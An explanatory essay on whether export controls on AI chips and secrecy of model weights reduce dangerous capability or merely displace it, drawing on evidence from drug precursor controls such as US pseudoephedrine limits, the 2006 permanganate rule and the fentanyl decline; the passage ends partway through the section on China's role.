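# Whether controls on AI chips and model weights reduce dangerous capability or displace it

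## What upstream controls are and how they can fail

An upstream control restricts an input needed to make something harmful, rather than the harmful product or act itself. Laws that ration cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine are upstream controls, because illicit laboratories turn pseudoephedrine into methamphetamine. So are the parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention that cover weapon ingredients, and the rules on trade in nuclear material. Since 2022 the United States has taken the same approach to artificial intelligence (AI), mainly by restricting who may buy the most powerful computer chips. AI companies also impose an upstream control when they keep the files of their trained models secret. The dispute over all these measures is whether a buyer who loses access to an input ends up less capable or reaches the same capability some other way.

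Regulators have practical reasons for controlling inputs upstream. Harmful acts are scattered and often secret, and the damage may be complete before anyone detects them. Inputs tend to pass through fewer hands. Manufacturers and wholesalers have addresses, sales records and licences they could lose, and customs officers can inspect physical goods when they cross a border. The burden of these controls falls on lawful buyers, such as people buying cold medicine to treat a cold, who usually far outnumber those who intend harm.

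Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the same case for AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They expect governments to regulate the use of AI models as well, but see two gaps in relying on that alone. First, nobody can reliably find every place where a model is running, because a single copy needs little hardware and its holder can pass it on. Second, a single use can lead to disproportionate harm. For example, a person who obtains the design of a new pathogen from a model can share that design with anyone.

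### Compute, training and weights

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, especially those designed by the American company Nvidia. Because chips differ in performance, analysts often measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing capacity.

A developer trains a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, defined weights as parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it,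 and fairly cheap alterations can undo its safety training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar grew much more slowly over the same period, doubling every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and connecting more chips together. A government might therefore expect a developer that can't buy chips to fall behind.

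Running one copy of a large, finished model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of customers needs far more. Amazon's cloud business put running models at 90% of its workload. So chips matter both for creating a model and for using it on a large scale, and they matter least to somebody who wants a single copy for a single purpose.

This imbalance makes controlling chips very different from controlling weights. A restriction on chips affects who can create a leading model and how widely they can deploy it, but does little to constrain someone who already has the weights. A restriction on weights protects the result of that spending only until the first leak, because copying a file costs almost nothing and nobody can recall the copies.

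### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than any other input to AI.

Large clusters of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, so its owner needs a large building, permits and a power supply, and satellites can photograph the building. But satellite photos don't show what the chips are computing, and an owner who wants to avoid detection could build underground.

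Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two customers cannot use the same processing time. Published information cannot be controlled in these ways. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An official can count chips, look up how many operations each performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and write a threshold into a rule.

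The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had roughly 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

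The paper rates the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

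These ratings are the paper's own judgements of how feasible a control would be, and a feasible control can still achieve little. The paper lists smuggling and evasion among the risks, along with better algorithms, small specialised models that are dangerous without much compute, and "decoupling", in which the target builds its own supply chain. The row for trained models shows that weights are a candidate for control because few companies produce the best models, so few places need guarding. However, a copy that gets out is hard to find.

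### Five possible outcomes

Suppose a government bans the sale of an input and recorded sales to the target collapse. Five quite different things may have happened.

The hoped-for outcome is a real reduction, meaning that the target has less capability than it would otherwise have had and does not make up the difference. The right comparison is with what would have happened without the control. Comparing with the previous year can mislead badly, because AI models everywhere improve and a target may grow steadily more capable even under a control that is working.

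A second possibility is that controls only delay the target, which reaches the same level later. Capability lag is the time one group of models takes to reach the level another group has reached, and lengthening it is a large part of the purpose of American policy. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI while the United States advances its own. A delay of a few months is worth little if nobody uses it, but it is valuable if engineers spend it repairing software that a coming model could attack.

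Displacement occurs when an activity continues after a control is imposed, through another supplier, place, input or method. In the simplest case, the buyer gets the same input from a different supplier. Chatham House reports allegations that China has obtained chips through grey markets in third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them, is also a form of displacement. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, call it a path of least resistance for buyers who cannot import the hardware.

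The target may instead turn to making its own substitute. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that the controls clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance in chips. It is harder to say how much, because China adopted its national semiconductor policy in 2014 and already aimed to lead the world by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. Part of what Chinese factories have done since 2022 would therefore have happened anyway.

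The last possibility is a switch to an input the rule does not cover. The substitute may be almost the same as the restricted input. When BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to get below the threshold. The substitute may also be a different kind of input, such as a more efficient algorithm or distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities without its weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used both kinds of substitute. Chatham House credits its success to better memory management and synthetic data, and takes it as a sign that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. But the Congressional Research Service notes that DeepSeek also used H800s, so its success is a poor test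 of what methods alone can do.

In practice, some buyers usually give up, some wait and some find a smuggler. The offset share is the fraction of a control's potential effect that such substitution cancels. The channels also affect one another. Tang and Tran suggest that if governments tighten the rules on renting while some chips remain obtainable, customers may go back to buying hardware, which would put more pressure on smuggling routes. If countries define remote access differently, demand may shift to providers beyond the reach of American rules. These scenarios come from discussions with a working group, and the memo gives no figures for them, but they show why measuring one channel alone can give the wrong answer about overall access.

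### Who the target is

A control that stops one kind of target can miss another completely.

A rival state is the target most likely to produce a substitute for an advanced chip, because it has the money and patience to support a domestic chip industry through years of losses. It can also interfere with the control by using its own laws to set conditions on imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has allowed some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also purchases Chinese ones.

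A company is more exposed, since it wants to keep trading and cannot easily do without its suppliers, but it can restructure. The US government often restricts firms by adding them to the Entity List, which has included Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, for years. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium with Chinese government backing and reportedly transferred research teams and design skills with it. BIS never listed Honor, which then resumed partnerships with American and other foreign firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

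A small criminal or terrorist group has no prospect of building a chip factory or training a leading model, but it needs only one copy of a capable model. If an open-weight model is good enough for its purpose, restricting bulk chip exports hardly affects the group. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls work less well on small deployments, especially once weights are available. A control on weights might instead keep a model away from a group that has no other source, but do little about a state that can train its own or steal someone else's.

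Whether chip controls work therefore depends on the actor. Nearly all the American rules target China, and evidence that they slow Chinese developers is almost no help in judging whether they hinder terrorists.

### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

American export law reaches chips made in Taiwan because it can cover foreign products that depend on American technology, software or equipment. The seller then needs a licence from BIS, which may decide each application on its merits or start from a presumption of denial, in practice close to a ban. The main steps were these:

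- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, including the A100 and H100, and of equipment for making such chips.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the thresholds so that they also caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia then announced the H20, a cut-down H100.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the weights of some models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which nevertheless stayed legally in effect, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, points out.
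- April 2025: The government required a licence for the H20. In August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip, in exchange for a 25% payment, an arrangement that the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines. The Federal Register (2026) carries the resulting rule of January 15, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.
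- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to chips for data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access, and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary.

The policy tightened and loosened within a year, and Nvidia redesigned its products around each new threshold. There are no long periods under different rules to compare.

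### Why drug precursors are the natural comparison

A precursor is a chemical needed to make a drug or an explosive, and here the word also covers reagents that take part in the process without ending up in the product. Governments have restricted precursors for decades, often starting on a known date and in one country or state but not its neighbours. Meanwhile, police forces and health agencies recorded the price and purity of drugs, the laboratories they found and the people who arrived in hospital. Researchers can therefore see what happened to the harm as well as to sales of the precursor. Sastry and colleagues cite chemical-weapon precursors as a precedent for governing compute, but only to show that governments already control the inputs of dangerous technologies.

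Chips and model weights differ from drug-making chemicals in ways that affect whether the lessons carry over. Chemicals get used up, so a laboratory that loses its supplier stops when its stock runs out. A smuggled chip works for years, so even modest leaks add up, and one theft or release of model weights can supply everybody. Advanced chips are harder to substitute, which favours chip controls. A methamphetamine cook can switch to another recipe with fairly ordinary equipment, while the most advanced chips depend on machines that only one company makes. Danger is also harder to measure in AI, because a chemist can state the purity of a seized drug to the nearest percent, but nobody has an equally settled way to state how dangerous a model is.

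## Measuring displacement: the limits on cold medicine

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited retail sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, which most illicit methamphetamine recipes require. Shops had to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and in most of these states a customer could buy no more than 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Most also required identification, and 24 made shops keep a log of buyers. A federal law with similar terms took effect during 2006.

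Small laboratories relied on cold medicine because of earlier controls. From 1988 the federal government restricted bulk powder and later some tablets, but it exempted the blister packs sold in pharmacies. Each time, producers switched to whatever source remained unregulated.

The state laws took effect at different times, which helps to make them the best-measured case of displacement.

### Comparing states month by month

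Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective*, a paper published in final form the next year, used the uneven timing as a natural experiment. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the laws with too much, since police were already finding fewer laboratories before most of the laws began. The economists instead used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that have adopted a policy with the change over the same months in places that have not. Their basic model is:

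Y(s,t) = β × Law(s,t) + α(s) + γ(t) + ε(s,t)

Y is an outcome, such as the number of laboratories police found in state s in month t. Law is 0 before the state's restrictions begin and 1 afterwards, and β is the effect of the law. α(s) accounts for lasting differences between states, γ(t) accounts for changes common to all states in a given month, and ε(s,t) is what remains unexplained. The economists also ran versions that let each state follow its own trend. The method can fail if something else changed in the same states at the same time, but they found no sign that laboratory numbers were already diverging in the year before adoption.

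Nobody records methamphetamine use directly every month, so the researchers used two sets of drug tests, one of employees and one of hospital patients. Across states, the results of both closely matched the rates of use people reported in surveys.

| Outcome | Estimated change after a state's law |
|---|---|
| Laboratories found | 36% fewer |
| Production capacity within the state | 26% lower |
| Price per gram (average $49) | Between $1.83 lower and $2.89 higher, not significant |
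| Purity | 7% to 10% higher, weak evidence |
| Positive workplace tests | Close to zero |
| Positive hospital tests | No significant change, less precise |
| Arrests for sale or possession | No detectable change |

Capacity fell by a smaller percentage than the number of laboratories because the largest laboratories were the least affected. The number of laboratories able to make two to eight ounces per batch fell by 54%, while the estimated decline for larger ones was 22% and not statistically significant. If the laws had no effect on the larger laboratories, total capacity fell by only 17%.

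Several national retail chains planned to apply the restrictions in all their shops around August 2005. Customers in states without a law would then have faced limits too, which would make the laws' effect look smaller than it was. Dobkin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 22 states that had acted before that date and got much the same results.

The most likely explanation is that buyers found methamphetamine from elsewhere, mainly Mexico. Dobkin and colleagues cite a government estimate that the share of the American supply from large laboratories, mostly in Mexico, fell from 80% to 65% just before the state laws and returned to 80% afterwards. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures at the south-western border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%.

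However, steady consumption does not prove that imports replaced everything the laws removed. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that smaller domestic laboratories supplied 35% of American consumption in 2004, and seizures suggested that 53% came across the south-western border. If American laboratories of all sizes supplied between 35% and 47% of the drug, a 26% cut in their capacity removed only about 9% to 12% of the total supply. The workplace tests could rule out only falls of 10% or more in the share of employees testing positive, so they might have missed a loss of this size even if nobody had replaced it. They would also largely miss people taking less of the drug, because someone who halves a dose still tests positive for nearly as long. Dobkin and colleagues accept that the laws may have affected too small a share of supply to matter, that imports may have risen,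 or both.

### How much imports cancelled

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, aimed to separate the controls' effect on American producers from the later offsetting effect of imports. They also used difference-in-differences, but looked at how the effect varied across the country. Laboratory seizures fell most in the middle of the United States. They take this as evidence of import substitution, since regions differ in how easily they can switch to Mexican supply. Near the border, imports may already have taken most of the market, while far from it they may have been too expensive to drive out every local producer.

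They then fitted an economic model of methamphetamine production to data on laboratory seizures and prices. The controls raised the costs of domestic producers by 114% to 190%. The model also let them estimate what prices would have done if buyers had been unable to turn to Mexico, and by that standard imports cancelled 62% to 83% of the price effect. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets*, a systematic review, list the regional results:

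| | Closest to the Mexican border | Farthest from it |
|---|---|---|
| Import share before the controls | About 60% | 40% |
| Import share afterwards | 75% to 85% | 60% to 75% |
| Price rise | 30% to 35% | 40% to 55% |

Imports gained ground in both regions, but prices rose less where Mexican supply was close at hand.

The percentage that Freylejer and Orr calculate is an offset share. Its formula is:

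offset share = 1 − (actual effect ÷ effect without substitution)

Suppose a control would raise a drug's price by 150% if nobody could find another source, but the price actually rises by 40%. The offset share is 1 − (40 ÷ 150), which means substitution has cancelled 73% of the potential increase. Buyers still pay 40% more than they would without the control.

An offset share of zero means that substitution made no difference. At 100%, the outcome is the same as if the government had done nothing, and above 100% the control has made the outcome worse. The share depends on which outcome one measures. A law can close many local laboratories, nearly all of them for good, while imports cancel most of its effect on price and nearly all of its effect on use.

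The effect without substitution is hard to calculate because nobody can observe it. Freylejer and Orr estimate it with their model, so their answer depends on how accurately the model describes producers' and importers' behavior. A rough check is to assume that producers without foreign competition would have passed on their whole cost increase, raising prices by 114% to 190%. Comparing the lower price rise in each region with the lower cost estimate, and the higher with the higher, gives offset shares of 65% to 82%, close to the published range.

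### Why the price estimates differ

A price rise of 30% to 55% seems to contradict Dobkin and colleagues, whose estimates range from a 4% fall to a 6% rise. The most likely explanation is that the two papers measure different things.

The term γ(t) in the first model removes any price movement that all states share. Methamphetamine crosses state lines easily, so a law in one state can affect prices in its neighbours. If buyers in Missouri turn to Mexican supply after losing their local laboratories, they compete for it with buyers in Kansas, and the price may rise equally in both states. Comparing the two states would then show no effect. The analysis by Dobkin and colleagues can show whether a state's law made the drug more expensive there than elsewhere, but it cannot detect a rise shared by the whole country. A model of the entire market can include that rise.

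There is some sign that methamphetamine became more expensive nationwide. Average purity dropped sharply at the end of 2005 while the price per gram, unadjusted for purity, showed no clear shift, so buyers were paying more for the same amount of pure drug. But purity had also swung widely before the laws, as Dobkin and colleagues point out, and Mexico began restricting precursor imports in 2005, which could also have raised American prices.

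The laws probably raised prices nationally, but the size of the rise is much less certain than the fall in laboratory numbers. Giommoni and colleagues call the increases "minimal", which is hard to reconcile with the figures in their own table. The increases are small only compared with the rise that Freylejer and Orr expect would have occurred without imports.

### Did the laws change crime?

Successive versions of a study by the economist Rocco d'Este reached opposite conclusions about whether crime fell after the limits on cold medicine. *Drugs and Crime in the US* (2015), a preliminary draft, reported that property and violent crime fell by 8% to 16%. A revised version, *Breaking the Crystal Meth Economy*, put the fall at about 10%. The published article, *Breaking the Crystal Methamphetamine Economy* (2021), reported that both kinds of crime rose by around 3% to 4%, for up to seven months.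 Giommoni and colleagues also list increases, in larceny, burglary and aggravated assault.

The revised draft attributed the fall in crime to a decline of 30% to 35% in methamphetamine use. Part of the evidence for that decline came from national figures from before and after the laws, which cannot separate the laws' effect from other nationwide changes. Dobkin and colleagues had compared states and found no decline in use. The published article no longer assumes a large decline. It describes the laws as having a limited effect on supply and none on demand, and its evidence of rising crime is stronger in counties where laboratories had operated.

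A rise in crime is at least plausible. Under the revised draft's theory, dependent users may steal more to pay for the drug when its price rises, and only a large enough rise discourages such crime. The published estimate supersedes the others, but because the result changed sign between versions, it deserves less weight than the fall in the number of laboratories.

### Why laboratory counts and seizures mislead

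The number of laboratories police find is the number operating multiplied by the chance of discovering each one, and a law can change both. Dobkin and colleagues mention reports that some police departments visited people whose names kept appearing in the pharmacy logs, which could raise the chance of discovery. If a law halves the number of laboratories but makes each one 10% more likely to be found, police find 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 times as many as before, so the count falls by 45% when the true fall is 50%. If police turned their attention elsewhere, the count would exaggerate the law's success instead.

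A count of laboratory incidents also treats a kitchen producing an ounce at a time the same as a factory, and a national count leaves out factories abroad. According to the National Institute on Drug Abuse, laboratory incidents in the United States fell from 15,256 in 2010 to 3,036 in 2017. That decline doesn't show that the drug was disappearing, since Midgette and Reuter (2024) describe methamphetamine as cheaper and more potent than it was during the wave of use in the early 1990s.

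Worldwide figures are also hard to interpret. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the number of laboratories dismantled fell by 94% and the quantity of precursors intercepted fell by 85%. UNODC attributes those declines to larger-scale production, moves to countries with weaker controls and a narrower definition of a laboratory, which now excludes storage, packaging and chemical dumping sites.

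Seizures of the finished drug depend on how much traffickers ship, how well they hide it and how hard the authorities search, so a rise or fall in seizures doesn't by itself show whether the trade has grown or shrunk. American seizures have declined in recent years, but UNODC reports that the drug's purity stayed at around 95% from 2021 to 2024.

The price of a pure gram is a better guide, because a real shortage should raise it wherever the drug comes from. Drug tests and hospital records reflect the harm more directly, but many things besides supply affect them.

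### Mississippi's prescription law

The retail limits did not keep American laboratories closed. Some producers got round them by "smurfing", in which a group of people each buy an amount below the legal limit. Production also shifted back from Mexico, where the American laws had displaced it, after the Mexican government announced in 2007 that it would ban imports of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine from 2008. The US Department of Justice reports that production in Mexico fell in 2007 and 2008 and that American production rose again.

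Mississippi responded in July 2010 by requiring a doctor's prescription for medicines containing pseudoephedrine. Oregon was the only other state with such a rule, so Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, could not compare many states adopting at different times. Instead, they compared Mississippi with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other places chosen to resemble it before the law. The mixture consisted almost entirely of Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri and Kentucky.

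Over the next two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic version. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the economists repeated the calculation for each of the other places as if it had passed the law. None showed as large an effect.

They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine. Mississippi's prices were erratic even before the law, so a small change would have been hard to detect. But prices had tripled relative to their trend after the closure of a major precursor supplier in 1995, and a shortage close to that size would have been obvious. This comparison mostly avoids the problem that limits the one by Dobkin and colleagues, because one small state's law is unlikely to change the national price.

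Cunningham and colleagues could not examine use because Mississippi's hospital and treatment records were missing or incomplete. According to a document from the Oregon Legislature, estimated past-year use was stable from 2004 to 2013 in Mississippi, Oregon and the states around them. These estimates could miss a modest change, but they show no fall in use to match the fall in laboratories.

Fewer laboratories are still a benefit. Making methamphetamine produces toxic waste and can start fires, which harm even neighbours who have nothing to do with the drug. A prescription rule can be worth having for that reason alone, though it makes cold medicine harder for patients to get.

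### Canada, the Czech Republic and Australia

In the American case, the finished drug crossed the border. In the three other countries that Giommoni and colleagues cover, the precursor sometimes moved instead, or more organised groups took over the trade. The evidence from those countries is thinner, and researchers mostly offered their explanations after seeing the results.

Canada introduced controls on wholesale trade in three stages between January 2003 and January 2004. Hospital admissions linked to methamphetamine rose by about 20% after each of the last two stages, with no corresponding change for cocaine, opioids or alcohol. In the United States, average methamphetamine purity rose by about 16 percentage points after the first stage and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that Mexican producers replaced Canadian ones and supplied a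 purer drug. If the controls caused the rise in admissions, their offset share on that measure was above 100%. But the controls applied to the whole of Canada at once, leaving no unregulated province for comparison, and methamphetamine use may have been growing anyway.

The Czech Republic tightened its retail rules in 2009. Petruželka and Barták found no subsequent reduction in arrests or in non-fatal poisonings needing hospital care. They suggest that the trade shifted to more organised groups, which bought precursors in neighbouring countries with looser rules. The controls may therefore have driven out amateurs without reducing the methamphetamine supply.

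Something similar may have happened in parts of the United States. NPR (2007) reported on the spread of Mexican methamphetamine and quoted a warning that people who did not pay for drugs bought on credit could have their cars burned or their families hurt.

In Queensland, Australia, pharmacies began recording pseudoephedrine sales in a shared electronic system called Project STOP in 2005. Police detections of laboratories fell gradually until mid-2008, then rose significantly once 90% of pharmacies had joined. The rise could mean that more people were making methamphetamine, or that the system was helping police find them. Arrests for production did not change significantly, while arrests for supply increased. Treatment admissions jumped after the system began, declined for more than two years after a further restriction in January 2006, and rose again when reporting became compulsory in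 2008.

Researchers attribute the system's limited effect on production to new cooking methods, changes in policing, a growing number of small laboratories and, perhaps most importantly, imports. NDARC, an Australian drug research centre, found that crystal methamphetamine was mainly imported, while the powder and base forms were mainly made locally. A register of pharmacy sales could therefore do little to reduce the supply of crystal.

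## When precursor controls cut supply, and for how long

Pharmacy limits mainly affected the small-scale methamphetamine trade. Governments have also restricted wholesale trade in drug-making chemicals, and twice they shut down a company that was supplying traffickers in bulk. Giommoni and colleagues searched 13 databases for studies that measured the effects of such controls. They kept 26 studies covering 37 interventions, and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective.

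| Target of the intervention | Number | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| A single company | 2 | 2 |

The retail score is too favorable. For example, the review describes the American state laws as effective at reducing laboratory seizures, although consumption did not change. It also counts an August 1995 federal law and a supplier's closure that year as two successes, when both explain the same fall in methamphetamine use.

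Nearly all the studies used an interrupted time series. This method projects a monthly figure from its past pattern, then tests whether the actual figure departed from the projection when the control began. It can allow for trends and seasons, but it cannot separate the control's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Giommoni and colleagues rated the risk of this problem as high in seven studies. Twelve of the 26 studies come from one team, led by James K. Cunningham (not the Cunningham of the Mississippi study), so the evidence is less independent than 26 separate studies would be.

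The failures had three main causes. Some rules covered chemicals that producers were not using. In 2005 the United States restricted mixtures containing a chemical needed to make heroin, but producers relied on the pure form, which an earlier law already covered. The new rule may still have closed off a fallback. Other rules, including the federal retail limits of 2001 and 2006, affected only small producers, because large laboratories do not buy from pharmacies. In the remaining cases the rules targeted the right supply, but traffickers found another source, as happened after the Canadian and Czech controls.

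The review offers little evidence about drug markets today. Twenty of the studies are American, 23 concern methamphetamine and none covers fentanyl. The most recent intervention dates from 2010, before chemists began designing precursors to fall outside the legal lists. None of the studies covers enforcement in detail, so it is unclear whether the successful rules were better written or just better enforced.

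### Closing a dominant supplier

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors by closing a company that had been diverting them to illicit producers. Dobkin and Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, treatment admissions fell by 35%, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Felony methamphetamine arrests also halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

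The effect faded quickly. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were approaching their old levels within 18 months.

Other records support most of this account. In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) compared several national indicators after the controls of 1989, 1995 and 1997. In the year after the 1995 measures, emergency department visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31%, while visits involving other drugs rose by 6%. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996.

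Their price series, however, showed no rise in 1995. It was a quarterly national average, and Dobkin and Nicosia studied California, so a short regional spike could have been averaged out. It is still odd that a tripling in price did not show up. The fall in use and purity is better established than the size of the price rise.

In March 2007, Mexico closed a chemical company accused of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine (Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan, 2016, *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption*). Giommoni and colleagues report that methamphetamine treatment admissions then fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and that the number of Americans who had used the drug in the past month fell by 45%. Use had partly recovered by 2013 but was still below its former level when the data ended in 2014.

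Mexico then required prescriptions for pseudoephedrine in September 2007 and banned it almost completely in 2008. Neither step had a measurable effect in the United States, though the ban coincided with a further 15% fall in treatment admissions in Mexico. The ban may have had less effect than the earlier action against one firm because that firm had handled a large share of the illicit trade, and because producers were already turning to other methods by 2008, which yielded a weaker drug. It is also hard to say how much each measure contributed, since they came close together and traders may have pulled back before the ban took effect.

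The Mexican results also call for caution because Cunningham's team dated Mexico's earlier import limits inconsistently. Two of their papers used November 2005, when the limits took effect, but a third used January 2005, when the government had only decided to act. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, points out that the January date coincides with a sharp change in the third paper's data. He found no evidence of manipulation, but recommends that researchers register their methods before looking at the results.

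### Cocaine after the 2006 permanganate rule

The largest and longest effect in the review followed a US rule on sodium permanganate, a direct substitute for the potassium permanganate that cocaine producers use. The United States had regulated potassium permanganate since 1989, but American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s. In December 2006 the government extended the controls to the substitute, requiring distributors to register with the DEA and keep records of large transactions.

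Cunningham, Callaghan and Liu (2015), in *US federal cocaine essential ('precursor') chemical regulation impacts on US cocaine availability*, tested whether the price, purity and seized quantity of cocaine shifted after this rule and three earlier ones. Giommoni and colleagues summarise the results for the 2006 rule, along with those of two later studies:

| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
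| Price | 100% higher |
| Purity | 35% lower |
| Cocaine seizures | 22% lower |
| People using in the past year | 32% fewer |
| People using in the past month | 29% fewer |
| Monthly cocaine-related hospital stays, pregnant women | 221 fewer |
| Monthly cocaine-related hospital stays, newborns | 128 fewer |

The studies followed these outcomes for five to eight years and found little or no recovery. Without sending anyone to prison, a paperwork requirement for one industrial chemical apparently cut American cocaine use by about a third.

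Giommoni reports that Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the work the "most significant drug policy paper of this century" and added that if it was not, it must be wrong. His *Commentary on Cunningham et al. (2015)* (2015), subtitled "miracle from a black box?", supported more research to verify the conclusions.

Giommoni's main doubt is about timing. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, so most of what dealers were selling in early 2007 would have come from leaves harvested in 2005, well before the rule. Yet the estimated effects begin almost at once. Cunningham's team argue that producers kept no stockpile of the chemical, so they felt the shortage right away. That explains a rapid fall in production, but not why cocaine already on its way to dealers became scarcer. Dealers who heard that a shortage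 was coming might have diluted their stock or raised prices, though Giommoni finds it implausible that a producer's difficulties in Colombia would immediately affect a dealer in New York.

Colombian policy also changed at about the same time. Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister in July 2006 and shifted the emphasis from destroying coca crops to attacking laboratories and shipments. Between 2006 and 2009 cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26%. Cunningham's team had found no similar break for heroin or marijuana, which makes a general change in American drug use or policing a less likely explanation. But this does not rule out a cause that affected only cocaine, such as the Colombian campaign.

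Many different indicators moved together, so cocaine very probably did become scarcer in the United States from about 2007. It is unclear how much the permanganate rule contributed. Giommoni and colleagues suggest a good test, which is to look at other countries that get their cocaine from South America. If the rule disrupted South American production, price and purity should have shifted in those countries too.

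### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so potent that dealers have to dilute it heavily. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines why the rise in American deaths from synthetic opioids suddenly reversed. Deaths had risen more than 25-fold over 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third.

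Reuter, Caulkins and their colleagues think that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade contributed, and that Chinese restrictions on precursors may have caused the disruption. Reuter and Caulkins had been cautious about the methamphetamine controls in 2003.

*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026), a news account of the paper, reports that the average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024. Dealers often respond to a shortage by diluting the drug instead of raising the price. The number of fentanyl seizures also fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, while politicians were demanding more enforcement.

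Users also complained of a shortage on Reddit. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, a conference abstract, reports that the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (0.1%) on one forum between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 (3.6%) from then until October 2024. People who post on Reddit are not typical of fentanyl users, and complaints can spread by imitation, but the posts do not depend on what the police chose to seize.

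The best argument for a cause outside the United States is that opioid deaths also began to fall in Canada in the third quarter of 2023, as did hospital admissions and ambulance calls. Drug policies in the two countries differ considerably, and Canadian groups make much of the fentanyl used there, whereas Mexican groups make most of what Americans use. A crackdown on the Mexican border or a war between cartels would not explain the Canadian decline, but producers in both countries bought their precursors from China.

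### Whether China caused it

The evidence about China itself is weaker because American opioid deaths had begun to fall months before Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. At that summit, their governments agreed to act against precursor suppliers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), the Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances. The Chinese embassy told the newspaper that the government had shut down 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025.

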